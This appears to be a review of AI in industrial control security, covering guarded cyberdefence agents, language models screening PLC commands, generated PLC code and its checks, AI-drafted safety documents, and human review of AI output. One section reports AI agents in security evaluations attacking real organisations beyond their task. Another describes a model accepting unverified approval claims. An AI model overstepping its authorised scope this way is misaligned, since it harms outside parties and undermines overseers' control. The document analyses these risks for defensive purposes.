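Trips are the most urgent actions, but a conventional safety function already performs them without AI. Changing a setpoint rarely stops an intruder. An agent that defends the network therefore has little need for permission to do either. Blocking an outside address is a better action to allow, because an intruder can do a lot in a few minutes and a mistaken block is easy to remove.

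*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes automating only passive, reversible actions at first, such as extra logging for a limited time, decoys in isolated places, and moving an alert up the analysts' queue. Before the system goes live, its owners would write a catalogue of permitted actions, listing for each the equipment affected, the likely side effects, the approval required, the maximum duration and the way to undo it. "Block this address at the remote-access gateway for 60 minutes" comes much closer to qualifying than "block suspicious traffic", which leaves open which traffic, for how long and with whose approval. The time limit also means that a mistaken block ends after an hour even if nobody notices it.

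Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow the operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where it defines the conditions in which a system may act by itself. They would authorise autonomous cyberdefence only when its actions are bounded and people can interrupt them, recover from them and reconstruct what happened from the records. A change to the chlorine dose at the waterworks fails this test, because nobody can call back water that has already reached the mains.

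### Why isolating a controller can be hazardous

Unplugging an infected office computer from the network is a routine precaution that may disrupt one employee's work for an afternoon. A PLC, however, may need its network connection to run the process properly. Suppose the level sensor at the waterworks is at the tower, a kilometre from the well, and sends its readings to the PLC over the network. If an agent isolates the PLC, the outcome depends on how the PLC was programmed to handle a missing reading.

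If the PLC keeps using the last reading, and that reading was low, the pump will run until the tower overflows. If the PLC stops the pump instead, the town has only the water in its tower. If the tower holds two days' supply when full, a full tower gives the staff time to drive out and run the pump by hand, but a tower at 10 per cent would be empty in about five hours. In both cases the operator's screen no longer shows what the pump is doing.

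CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a joint guide with four other US departments and agencies, warns that aggressive isolation of OT can lead to safety incidents or shutdowns. The guide says that shutting a plant down may be the right choice if an intruder has compromised the safety network, because it limits the loss to money, but that the plant may be able to keep running if only a disconnected engineering workstation is compromised. It advises operators to decide in advance when and where to disconnect systems and who may do it, and to keep emergency access that security controls cannot block.

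Ordinary security maintenance can also cause physical damage. The US Department of Defense (DoD) security requirements for control systems describe a case at a NASA research facility. A security patch caused a reboot that stopped the equipment monitoring a large engineering oven, and the oven caught fire and destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

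### One command in two plant states

Whether isolation is safe depends on the level in the tower, and the safety of many ordinary commands also depends on the state of the plant. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) examined whether language models can decide if a PLC should carry out a command written in plain English. One of the commands is "Open inlet valve for filling". The plant's rules allow it when the mixing tank is 50 per cent full but forbid it at 96 per cent, presumably because the tank could overflow.

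A model that sees only the command receives exactly the same text in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it will be wrong in one of them. Guessing does not help either. If the model answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q at 50 per cent and with probability 1 − q at 96 per cent, so the expected number of right answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2

This holds for any model, however capable. Giving the model the rules changes nothing if it still does not know the level.

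Taukoor and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair has the same command in two plant states, one requiring "allow" and the other "deny". In 12 pairs, the states differ in only one reading. The rules for the filling station came from a real PLC program, and the researchers wrote the others. Further cases brought the test to 50 decisions, 33 on unsafe commands and 17 on safe ones.

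Four fairly small open-weight models judged each case with the command alone, then with the rules added, then with the current readings as well. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and denial rates.

| Model | Pairs right, command only | Pairs right, with rules | Pairs right, with rules and readings | Unsafe commands allowed, with readings | Safe commands denied, with readings |
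|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 33 | 1 of 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 33 | 3 of 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 20 of 33 | 2 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 33 | 15 of 17 |

Models got three pairs right without readings by luck, since the prompts in each pair were identical and the models' answers varied from run to run. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the models' inability to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and was right 66 per cent of the time, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right 34 per cent of the time. Their scores differed only because the test contained more unsafe commands than safe ones.

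The paper's title fits the tests without readings, which no model could have passed reliably, but it fits the last test less well. In that test, all four models had everything they needed and their scores still ranged from 0 to 13, so the remaining errors came from the models. Llama 3.1 8B allowed only one unsafe command because it denied nearly everything. The best model also allowed one unsafe command in 33. Even if the cases were independent, its true rate of allowing unsafe commands could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is outside SIL 1. The study did not include larger models, which might do better.

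A short conventional program that applied the rules to the readings got all 15 pairs right. It was almost certain to, because the same rules defined the right answers, so its score doesn't show whether the rules would keep a real plant safe. The result does suggest that it would be sensible to have a language model translate the operator's request and an ordinary program decide whether to allow it, once someone has written down the rules and connected the readings.

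A model needs less information to judge some commands. If an operator asks for a pump speed above the permitted maximum, the model needs only the rules to refuse. Adding the rules raised Mistral 7B's refusals of such commands from 8 of 35 to 32 of 35.

Filters that look for harmful text are a poor way to screen commands to a control system. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the plant state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. The researchers also told Mistral 7B to translate commands into controller changes and refuse unsafe ones. It still proposed a change for all ten commands that included an unverified claim of approval, which any intruder could make.

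### Fixed limits and a verified fallback

A runtime guard puts the conventional program between the agent and the equipment. For the inlet valve, it needs the highest level at which it can still close the valve in time:

highest safe level = 100 − fill rate × longest delay − sensor error

Suppose the tank fills by 2 percentage points a minute, the valve takes three minutes to close, the reading may be a minute old, and the sensor may be off by 1 point (invented figures). The limit is then 100 − 2 × 4 − 1 = 91 per cent. The guard blocks commands to open the valve above this limit, and closes the valve if it is already open. Starting to close it at 96 per cent would be too late, because the tank could gain another 6 points before the valve shut.

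If the reading could be 20 minutes old, the longest delay would be 23 minutes and the limit would fall to 53 per cent. A guard should therefore reject old readings as well as dangerous commands. Taukoor and colleagues gave their models only complete and current readings, so they did not test how the models handle stale ones.

Refusing a command is sometimes not enough, because the plant still needs something to control it. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), provides a fallback. An advanced controller runs the process while the process stays within a range of states from which a simpler, verified controller can recover. A monitoring program switches to the simple controller before the process leaves that range. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the advanced controller.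 At the waterworks, an AI program could schedule the pump for hours when electricity is cheap, and the PLC's original program would take over if the tower came close to overflowing or running dry.

Ghanem applies a similar idea to security settings. A learned policy proposes an action, and a separate "safety shield" checks it:

- if the shield approves the action, the system carries it out;
- if not, the system carries out a fixed fallback, such as leaving the settings as they are.

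The shield blocks scans of fragile controllers, unauthorised changes to safety systems, and anything that delays control messages beyond a set limit. *CyberLLM* (2026) describes a similar guard for cars that checks each action an AI agent proposes against formal security rules.

In Ghanem's simulation of 1,000 attacks on a small factory, the attacker reached the physical process in 3.3 per cent of cases against the adaptive system, 7.1 per cent against defences that reacted to simple thresholds, and 24.7 per cent against fixed defences. The adaptive system also raised 11 false alarms a day, compared with 22 for the threshold rules. All the strategies worked under the same hard safety limits, so the comparison does not show how much the shield contributed. In the published design, the shield checks each action using the same estimate of the plant's state as the policy, so one wrong estimate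 could cause errors in both. A guard at the waterworks should measure the tower level independently of the policy, preferably with another sensor.

Simplex is harder to apply to a network than to a tank. An engineer can calculate when a tank will overflow, but nobody has a comparable formula for when a utility can no longer recover from an intrusion. An intruder may also have tampered with the fallback, the PLC's original program, so someone has to compare it with a known good copy before the waterworks relies on it.

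The 2025 guidance on AI from CISA and its partners calls for operators to be able to switch any AI-enabled process back to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to switch. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills for manual work. Manual operation is of little use as a fallback if the staff who know how to run the equipment by hand have retired.

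### Simulation and the separate safety system

Fixed limits may miss harm from a permitted action taken at a bad time. Isolating the PLC might break none of the guard's rules but still leave the tower empty by morning. Simulating the action in a digital twin, starting from current readings, could reveal this before the agent acts. However, the simulation is only as accurate as its model of the plant. If a valve is stuck shut but the twin models it as working, the twin will overestimate how much water reaches the tower. A twin also costs money to build and maintain, so it makes more sense for isolating equipment than for blocking an address, where a mistake is easy to reverse.

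If the agent, the guard and the simulation all fail, the safety instrumented system remains in place, as long as the agent cannot log in to it or change its settings. CISA's 2025 guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, which is a reason not to give an agent any such access. But a safety system protects only against the hazards that engineers built it for. The chlorine trip cannot refill the tower, so the guard needs its own rule setting the lowest water level at which an agent may isolate the PLC.

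### Neuro-Agentic Control on SWaT

Some researchers want to use a trained model to check another model's actions. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, combined a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts series of measurements. They tested the combination on recorded water levels from one tank at SWaT, the research plant in Singapore:

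1. TimesFM forecasts the level for the next 24 time steps.
2. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 millimetres, the language model proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.
3. A conventional program rejects proposals that add water, drain more than 60 millimetres per step, or last fewer than 5 or more than 50 steps.
4. The system estimates the effect of each remaining proposal and chooses the one with the lowest peak. If none lowers the peak, it does nothing.

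For the estimate in the last step, the system subtracts the drained water from the forecast:

new level = forecast level − drain per step × number of steps drained so far

Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials with artificial disturbances in the data, and repeated them with two older types of neural network, LSTM and TCN, as the forecaster. They report that the system with TimesFM prevented a breach of the 1,000-millimetre limit in 33.3 per cent of trials, compared with 26.7 per cent for LSTM and 13.3 per cent for TCN. These shares include trials in which the forecaster predicted no breach, so there was nothing to prevent, and the three forecasters rank differently when those trials are excluded.

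| Forecaster | Trials | Breaches predicted | Predicted peak brought below the limit | Share of predicted breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 15 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| LSTM | 15 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| TCN | 15 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Neither calculation shows which system is safest. No valves opened or water moved during the trials, so each "prevented" breach was calculated by subtracting an assumed amount of drainage from a forecast. The forecasters also predicted different numbers of breaches, and the trials cannot show which forecaster was right.

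A more basic problem is that the formula lowers every level in the forecast when water is drained and raises every level when water is added, whatever TimesFM has predicted. The test for a lower peak will therefore accept every proposal to drain and reject every proposal to fill, which the fixed check in the third step already does. TimesFM affects when the system acts and how it ranks proposals, but it cannot detect a harmful drain. The method sets no penalty for emptying the tank, and its fixed limits would allow the system to drain 60 millimetres per step for 50 steps, or 3,000 millimetres in total, from a tank holding about 1,000.

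The forecaster also depends on a sensor that the attacker may control. Two of the three kinds of disturbance imitate a biased or noisy sensor, and they account for two of the five breaches that the system was credited with preventing. In those cases the real tank might be at a normal level, and draining it would be the wrong response. An intruder who could falsify the level reading could use such a defence to empty the tank.

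Gopali and colleagues emphasise that the system never executed a hallucinated action. But it acted in only eight trials, so the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They write that the forecaster blocked proposals to add water, but their results table records no rejected hallucination in any trial. They acknowledge that their formula leaves out effects such as changing inflow and sensor delay, and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

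A learned forecaster could still be useful as an additional check that can refuse an action. It might predict that draining the tank now would leave the next treatment stage short of water, which a simple limit could miss. But it should not be allowed to approve anything that the fixed limits forbid. If a utility wanted to rely on the forecaster's approval as it relies on the chlorine trip, the forecaster would have to pass the same 598 test demands, including cases with falsified readings.

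### An update that fails everywhere at once

Defensive software needs extensive access to the computers it protects, so a fault in it can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, part of which runs in the core of the Windows operating system. Computers that installed the update crashed, and many could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

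No language model was involved. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made the software look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20. The company had not first tried this type of update on a small group of customers.

If many utilities buy the same AI agent from one vendor, it could fail in the same way at all of them. Suppose 300 waterworks use the agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day that it wrongly isolates the PLC. If the errors are independent, one waterworks will be affected about every three days, and neighbouring utilities or contractors can help. If every error comes from a faulty update that reaches all 300 at once, the long-run average number of errors is the same, but all 300 lose contact with their PLCs on the same day, about once every 2.7 years, and there are not enough contractors to help them all. Safety engineers call this a common-cause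 failure, and a low error rate at each site does not prevent it.

A utility can reduce this risk by waiting to install updates until other sites have run them for a while. It also needs a way to switch the agent off locally, without the vendor's help. CISA's 2025 guidance advises operators to negotiate control over when to disable AI features in the products they buy.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

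An agent can also do something that nobody authorised. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports similar incidents at Anthropic, which blamed misconfigured evaluations. These incidents show that assigning an agent a task does not reliably limit what it does. However, the agents were carrying out attack exercises, so the incidents do not show how often a defensive agent would exceed its task.

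The boundary therefore has to be enforced by systems that the agent cannot change. At the waterworks, the agent could have its own account on the remote-access gateway. The gateway would let it block outside addresses temporarily, enforce the time limit, and refuse every other command. CISA's 2025 guidance recommends logging an AI system under a different identity from those of people and other machines, so that staff can later see which actions it took. If the agent concluded that the PLC needed isolating, it could only raise a ticket and call the operator.

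## Writing control programs and safety documents

An agent with no access to the waterworks' PLC can still affect the pumps if an engineer installs a program it wrote. It can also affect the plant by leaving a hazard out of a safety document, because engineers will not design protection against that hazard. People have time to check programs and documents before using them, so writing them is less dangerous than acting on a live system, provided the checks find the mistakes that models make.

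### From a description to a running program

A PLC program usually begins as a control narrative, a plain-language description of what each pump and valve should do. Engineers turn this description into precise rules, a programmer writes the code, and a colleague reviews it. The team then tests the program in a simulator and on the equipment. A language model can help with any of these steps, including writing the tests.

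The PLC runs the program in short cycles called scans. In each scan it reads the sensors, does its calculations and updates its outputs. Some values, such as the time on a timer, carry over to the next scan, so a program can be right in one scan and wrong in the next.

Many programmers use Structured Text, a language that resembles ordinary program code but differs between manufacturers. According to *AutoPLC* (2024), when the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 wrote programs for Siemens' software, only 27 per cent compiled, meaning the software could translate them into a form the controller can run. For CODESYS, another common platform, the figure was 58 per cent. With the AutoPLC system, which gives a model examples from the manufacturer and feedback from the compiler, over 90 per cent compiled.

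### Two systems that check their own code

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, describe an early system from the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens. It works in a loop:

1. An engineer describes the task in plain language.
2. A language model drafts a design and writes the program in Structured Text.
3. A syntax checker looks for errors in the form of the code.
4. A model checker called nuXmv tests whether the program always obeys stated properties, such as "the pump is never on while the valve is shut".
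5. If a check fails, the language model receives the error message and repairs the code. An engineer can step in.

The "model" in "model checker" is a mathematical description of the program, not a language model. The checker considers every state this description allows, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tries. Fakih and colleagues report that their system raised the "generation success rate" from 47 to 72 per cent, and experts' rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. They used GPT-4 and other models of that period.

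Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SemaPLC, a later system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. SemaPLC first reads the existing project so that the code it writes uses the right names and connections. It then reviews the code against a checklist, compiles it and runs it with artificial sensor readings. After any change to the code, the program has to go through every check again. The system allows two repairs per check and reports the task as incomplete if the code still fails.

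One of its tasks came from a refinery. The program had to output 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor was faulty. SemaPLC's first version compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. The system exposed the error by simulating a low flow, and the model then corrected the code.

### Compile rates and correct programs

The table lists the programs that compiled separately from those that met each test's standard of correctness. The figures are averages over seven models for SemaPLC and eight for CycleBench, a test from *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

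| Test | Method | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaPLC, 117 separate tasks | Model without the system's tools | 85.5% | 55.3% |
| SemaPLC, 117 separate tasks | Full system | 99.2% | 72.6% |
| CycleBench, 301 tasks | Model alone | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| CycleBench, 301 tasks | LLM4PLC, without its model checker | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| CycleBench, 301 tasks | CycleGen, Chen and colleagues' own method | 94.9% | 83.3% |

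"Correct" means something different in each test. For the final grading, Tu and colleagues used a model checker and passed a program if the checker proved at least 80 per cent of the required properties. A program with five required properties could pass with one unproved, even if that property was the one that prevents an overdose. LLM4PLC's pass rate by the same standard was 30.2 per cent.

The grading can also be too harsh, because a property counts as failed whenever the checker reaches no conclusion. In a separate analysis of SemaPLC's output, the checker reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties for programs with timers. The properties can also be wrong. Before the test, engineers found defects in the grading criteria for 43 of the 117 tasks, including wrong constants and contradictions.

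CycleBench runs each program beside a reference program and compares their outputs after every scan. By this standard, LLM4PLC's use of compiler feedback increased the number of programs that compiled but not the number that worked. Even the best combination, GLM-5.2 with CycleGen, got only 87.7 per cent of the tasks right.

Chen and colleagues also ran SemaPLC on CycleBench with an older model, GPT-4o. SemaPLC got 45.9 per cent of the tasks right, compared with 72.8 per cent for GPT-4o alone. But SemaPLC's own checks accepted only 75 of the 301 programs, and 69 of those were correct. An engineer who used only the accepted programs would have found 8 per cent of them wrong, compared with 27 per cent from GPT-4o alone, but would have had to write the other 226 some other way. The comparison may understate what SemaPLC can do, because Chen and colleagues tested a reconstruction of it with a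 limited budget, and it competes with their own method.

None of these figures shows whether engineers would have made fewer mistakes in a first draft. Tu and colleagues cite internal project reports of a 45 per cent average reduction in development time. The companies reported this figure themselves, and it does not show how many errors remained.

### An interlock with a missing condition

An interlock is a rule that prevents equipment from running unless certain conditions hold. Suppose the control narrative for the waterworks says that the chlorine dosing pump may run only while the well pump is on, water is flowing and the chlorine reading is below 2 milligrams per litre. The flow condition matters because the well pump can run against a closed valve, and chlorine would then build up in the still water. A language model writes this line:

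`DosingPump := WellPumpOn AND (Chlorine < 2.0);`

The line compiles, because every name in it exists and the types match. The programmer then tries the first three cases in the table.

| Case | Well pump | Water flowing | Chlorine (mg/l) | Dosing pump should be | Program sets it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | On | Yes | 0.5 | On | On |
| Well pump stopped | Off | No | 0.5 | Off | Off |
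| Too much chlorine | On | Yes | 3.0 | Off | Off |
| Valve closed | On | No | 0.5 | Off | **On** |

All three cases pass. In the second case, the dosing pump stops only because the well pump is off, so the case doesn't test the flow condition, although it appears to. The fourth case, which changes only the flow, reveals the error. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and the program is right in seven of them. A programmer can test all eight, but 20 conditions would have more than a million combinations.

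A model checker can cover all the cases, but it checks only the properties it is given. If the only property is "if chlorine is 2.0 or higher, the dosing pump is off", the checker produces a valid proof even though the program is dangerous. If someone adds "if no water is flowing, the dosing pump is off", the checker reports the fourth case as a counterexample.

A program that never turned the dosing pump on would satisfy both properties but send untreated water to the town. The engineer therefore also needs a property requiring the pump to run when all three conditions hold. Even then, the proof covers only sensor readings, so if the flow sensor is stuck at "flowing", the program can satisfy every property and still add chlorine to water that isn't moving.

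A language model that writes both the code and the properties may leave the same condition out of both. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a program from Agents4PLC, another generate-and-verify system. A machine had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The code made it wait for the receiver's confirmation before letting go, but the receiver could confirm only after the machine had let go, so nothing moved. The generated properties contained the same misunderstanding, and the program passed its checks.

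Generating several answers doesn't ensure that a language model finds every safety requirement. *SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract safety requirements for car chips and to write properties for a formal checker. It generates the requirements several times and chooses an answer from the most consistent group, but this can't recover a requirement that is absent from every answer or from the original documents.

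At the waterworks, someone who has not seen the code should therefore derive the properties and test cases from the narrative. An operator who knows that the valve sometimes sticks may also notice a condition missing from the narrative.

### Errors between scans and in the plant

The timing of a test's output checks matters as much as its choice of inputs. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled and ran but behaved wrongly. Comparing only the outputs at the end of each test would have missed 98 of the failures. In one program, the code updated a sensor reading too late, so a timer used the previous reading and a light came on one scan late. Every output after that was correct. The same mistake in an interlock could let a pump start briefly when it should not.

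Tests written by a language model also contain errors. In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues ran 138 sets of model-written tests on programs known to be correct, and 63 sets rejected at least one correct result. The sets that accepted the correct program detected 73 per cent of the errors that the researchers deliberately introduced. A program may therefore fail because the test is wrong, and passing a set of tests is fairly weak evidence that the program is correct.

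Correct outputs may not be enough either, because equipment takes time to respond. PLCWorld connects each program to a simulated plant. In one of its examples, the program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of PLCWorld's easy and medium cases, but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In hard cases about moving machinery, its programs broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of runs. Kim and colleagues count completion and safety violations separately because a program can break a rule while completing its task. Four generate-and-verify systems, including versions of LLM4PLC and SemaPLC, did not consistently improve on GPT-5.5 alone. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated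 plant's behaviour with measurements from real equipment, so a program that succeeds in the simulation still needs tests on site.

### Invented functions and packages

A language model can invent a function, just as it can invent a firmware version. In a PLC program this usually does little harm, because the compiler rejects undefined names. In CycleBench, 146 programs failed to compile, and an invalid variable reference was the first reported error in 21 of them (14.4 per cent). Those 21 make up 1.4 per cent of the 1,505 programs that five models wrote directly. Some of these references may be spelling mistakes or missing declarations rather than inventions. Another four programs misused a function block, a reusable piece of PLC code.

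The same mistake is more dangerous in the scripts used alongside a PLC. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a Python script that copies tower levels into a spreadsheet, and the output includes a command to install a nonexistent package called "tower-level-reader". The command fails at first, but anyone can publish a package in a public repository. An attacker who notices that this name often appears in the model's output can publish malicious code under it. When another engineer runs the same command, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on a computer that may be able to reprogram the PLC.

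The CycleBench rates do not measure this risk, because they count names inside PLC programs rather than packages that a script downloads. Checking that a package exists is not enough, because the attacker has already published it. The waterworks could keep its own store of approved packages, block the engineering computer from public repositories, and have someone check who maintains a new package before adding it. An AI agent that installs packages by itself needs the same restriction, because otherwise it might download the malicious package before anyone has read the script.

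### Hazard studies and failure-mode analyses

The target for the chlorine trip was based on an estimate of how often a hazard, in this case an overdose, might occur. Engineers look for such hazards in a hazard study. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each component could fail and what would follow. A safety case then sets out the argument and evidence that the plant is safe enough. Language models seem well suited to this work because it consists largely of reading and writing documents.

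*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers, and 14 dealt with safety cases. The models quickly produced useful suggestions, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, made unstated assumptions and proposed weak countermeasures. Many of the studies used small or public examples. A public example, and perhaps its solution, may have been in a model's training data, so a good result on it may not carry over to a new plant.

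A fair comparison has to count the hazards a model misses as well as those it invents. Suppose experts find 20 hazards in the waterworks' dosing system, and a model lists 25 entries.

| Entry in the model's list | Number |
|---|---|
| Hazard that the experts also found | 15 |
| Real hazard that the experts missed | 2 |
| Duplicate | 4 |
| Impossible at this plant, such as a leak of chlorine gas where staff use only liquid | 4 |

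The model found 17 of the 22 known hazards, or 77 per cent, and the experts found 91 per cent. About a third of the model's entries were useless, but a reviewer who knows the plant can delete those in minutes. The five hazards it missed are more serious, because nothing in the list draws attention to them. If one of them is the closed valve, nobody will calculate how often it occurs or design protection against it. The two additional hazards are a good reason to use the model anyway, as long as the experts have made their own list first.

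Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose testing models against experts on unpublished cases, and measuring coverage, duplicates, unsupported claims and the time reviewers need. Their proposal is for medical devices, but the same measures would suit a waterworks. They also want each hazard a model lists to be linked to its source, its assumptions and the reviewer's decision. These links would let engineers find the affected entries when the waterworks replaces a pump.

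Models can also look for gaps in a safety case that people have written. Several of the reviewed papers use a model to suggest doubts about a safety claim, such as whether the chlorine alarm and the trip share a power supply. This is safer than having a model write the argument, because a mistaken doubt wastes some of the engineer's time but a mistaken assurance could leave a fault in place. The claim may still be false if the model raises no doubts.

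### Papers for a nuclear licence

The stakes are higher in nuclear licensing, where a company must explain to a regulator why its reactor will be safe. In July 2025, Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) reported new US deadlines of at most 18 months for licensing commercial reactor designs. National laboratories were making agreements with AI companies to speed up the work. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes an agreement between Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the start-up Atomic Canyon that also covers detailed computer simulations of reactor designs.

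The case for using language models is that much of the work consists of finding earlier documents, rewriting technical material in the required form and keeping hundreds of pages consistent. In one demonstration, the US Department of Energy and its partners used an AI system called Gordian to turn an existing safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into sections of a licence application. It produced 208 pages in a day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*

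These figures cover drafting but not checking. An engineer would need about 35 hours to check the pages at ten minutes each, or more than five 40-hour weeks if tracing every number and claim to its source took an hour per page. The demonstration also started from a finished analysis, so it does not show that a model can do the analysis.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, object that licensing exists to make people reason about a plant's safety, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. They argue that a model that generates the documents cannot serve this purpose, and that even a tiny mistake could be catastrophic. They also warn that giving models access to sensitive nuclear data could help weapons spread. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government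 to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting where safety is at stake. Khlaaf, quoted in the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, criticises Department of Energy slides that she says propose eliminating human intervention.

A plausible safety document can replace the analysis it should record. For example, an engineer writing the safety case for the chlorine trip has to explain why the alarm and the trip will not fail together. While looking for evidence, she may discover that both use the same sensor. A language model could instead write "the alarm and the trip use independent sensors" because safety cases usually contain such a sentence, and the document would look complete even though nobody had checked the wiring.

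This objection is strong when the analysis does not yet exist, but weaker when engineers have finished it and a model only searches it, reformats it or points out contradictions. The model can still change a number or drop a condition while rewriting. A utility could require its engineers to do the analysis and record their reasons before a model drafts anything, and then to trace each safety claim in the draft back to those records. An engineer would have to investigate any claim without a source there, even if it sounds right.

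## Checking AI output with people and with other models

Most of the safeguards described so far leave the last check to a person. An analyst reads the verdict on a login, a developer reviews a patch, or an engineer traces the claims in a safety document. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewer catches:

remaining error rate = AI's error rate × share of its errors that the reviewer misses

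If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer misses one error in ten, 0.5 per cent of cases are still wrong. That is one in 200, the figure the chlorine trip has to meet. If the errors are so plausible that the reviewer misses half of them, 2.5 per cent of cases, or one in 40, are still wrong. The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is a second model.

### Error rates under time pressure

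Engineers have long used human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make mistakes, chiefly in nuclear control rooms. Idaho National Laboratory developed one established method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published it in 2005. SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.001 for a simple action and 0.01 for a diagnosis (working out what is going on). The assessor then multiplies this by factors for the circumstances. Reviewing an AI tool's verdict is closer to a diagnosis, for which SPAR-H adjusts for time as follows.

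| Time available for the diagnosis | Factor | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | – | 1 |
| Barely enough, about two-thirds of the usual time | 10 | 0.1 |
| The usual time | 1 | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

High stress doubles the error probability. An operator at 3 a.m. with barely enough time and under high stress would misjudge about one case in five, so their checking would reduce the AI's error rate only from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Misleading instruments multiply the error probability by 50, to 0.5, even when there is enough time. In SPAR-H, "instruments" refers to gauges and displays, but a fluent summary that is wrong could have much the same effect.

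These figures are rough. The 0.001 comes from error rates for tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and assessors choose the factors by judgement. The method also predates language models, and the NRC has developed a newer one, IDHEAS-ECA. The size of the time factor is probably the most useful part of SPAR-H for a utility, because the utility can control how much time its reviewers have.

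### What reviewers miss

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) supports the more pessimistic of the two opening calculations. In an online survey, the researchers gave 86 Python programmers ten tasks each. Each task showed a short function, a description of its purpose and an assertion, which is a line of code that checks the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half of them were wrong. In one typical mistake, the function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance, but the assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, even though the distance between them is zero.

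The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Suppose reviewers with these rates check 2,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. They accept 51 wrong answers and 1,406 right ones, so the error rate among accepted answers falls from 5 to 3.5 per cent. They also send back 494 right answers, which someone has to examine again. The result might be worse at a plant, because reviewers who see one error in 20 answers probably check less carefully than people who see one in two. But the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a plant engineer may know the equipment better than the participants knew the functions.

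Review also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a five-week randomised trial at Meta in late 2024. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw more AI-suggested patches, apparently because they felt obliged to vet every one. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed the patch to the code's author and collapsed it for reviewers, but this also made it easier for reviewers to skip the patch.

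Evidence on security analysts is thinner and comes largely from interviews and case studies. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about overreliance than hallucination, and most wanted to keep a person in the loop. Many were willing to adopt language models anyway, citing competitive pressure. The paper proposes a future experiment in which senior and junior analysts investigate alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on fieldwork in a security operations centre, considers it unlikely that analysts will readily accept AI output unchecked.

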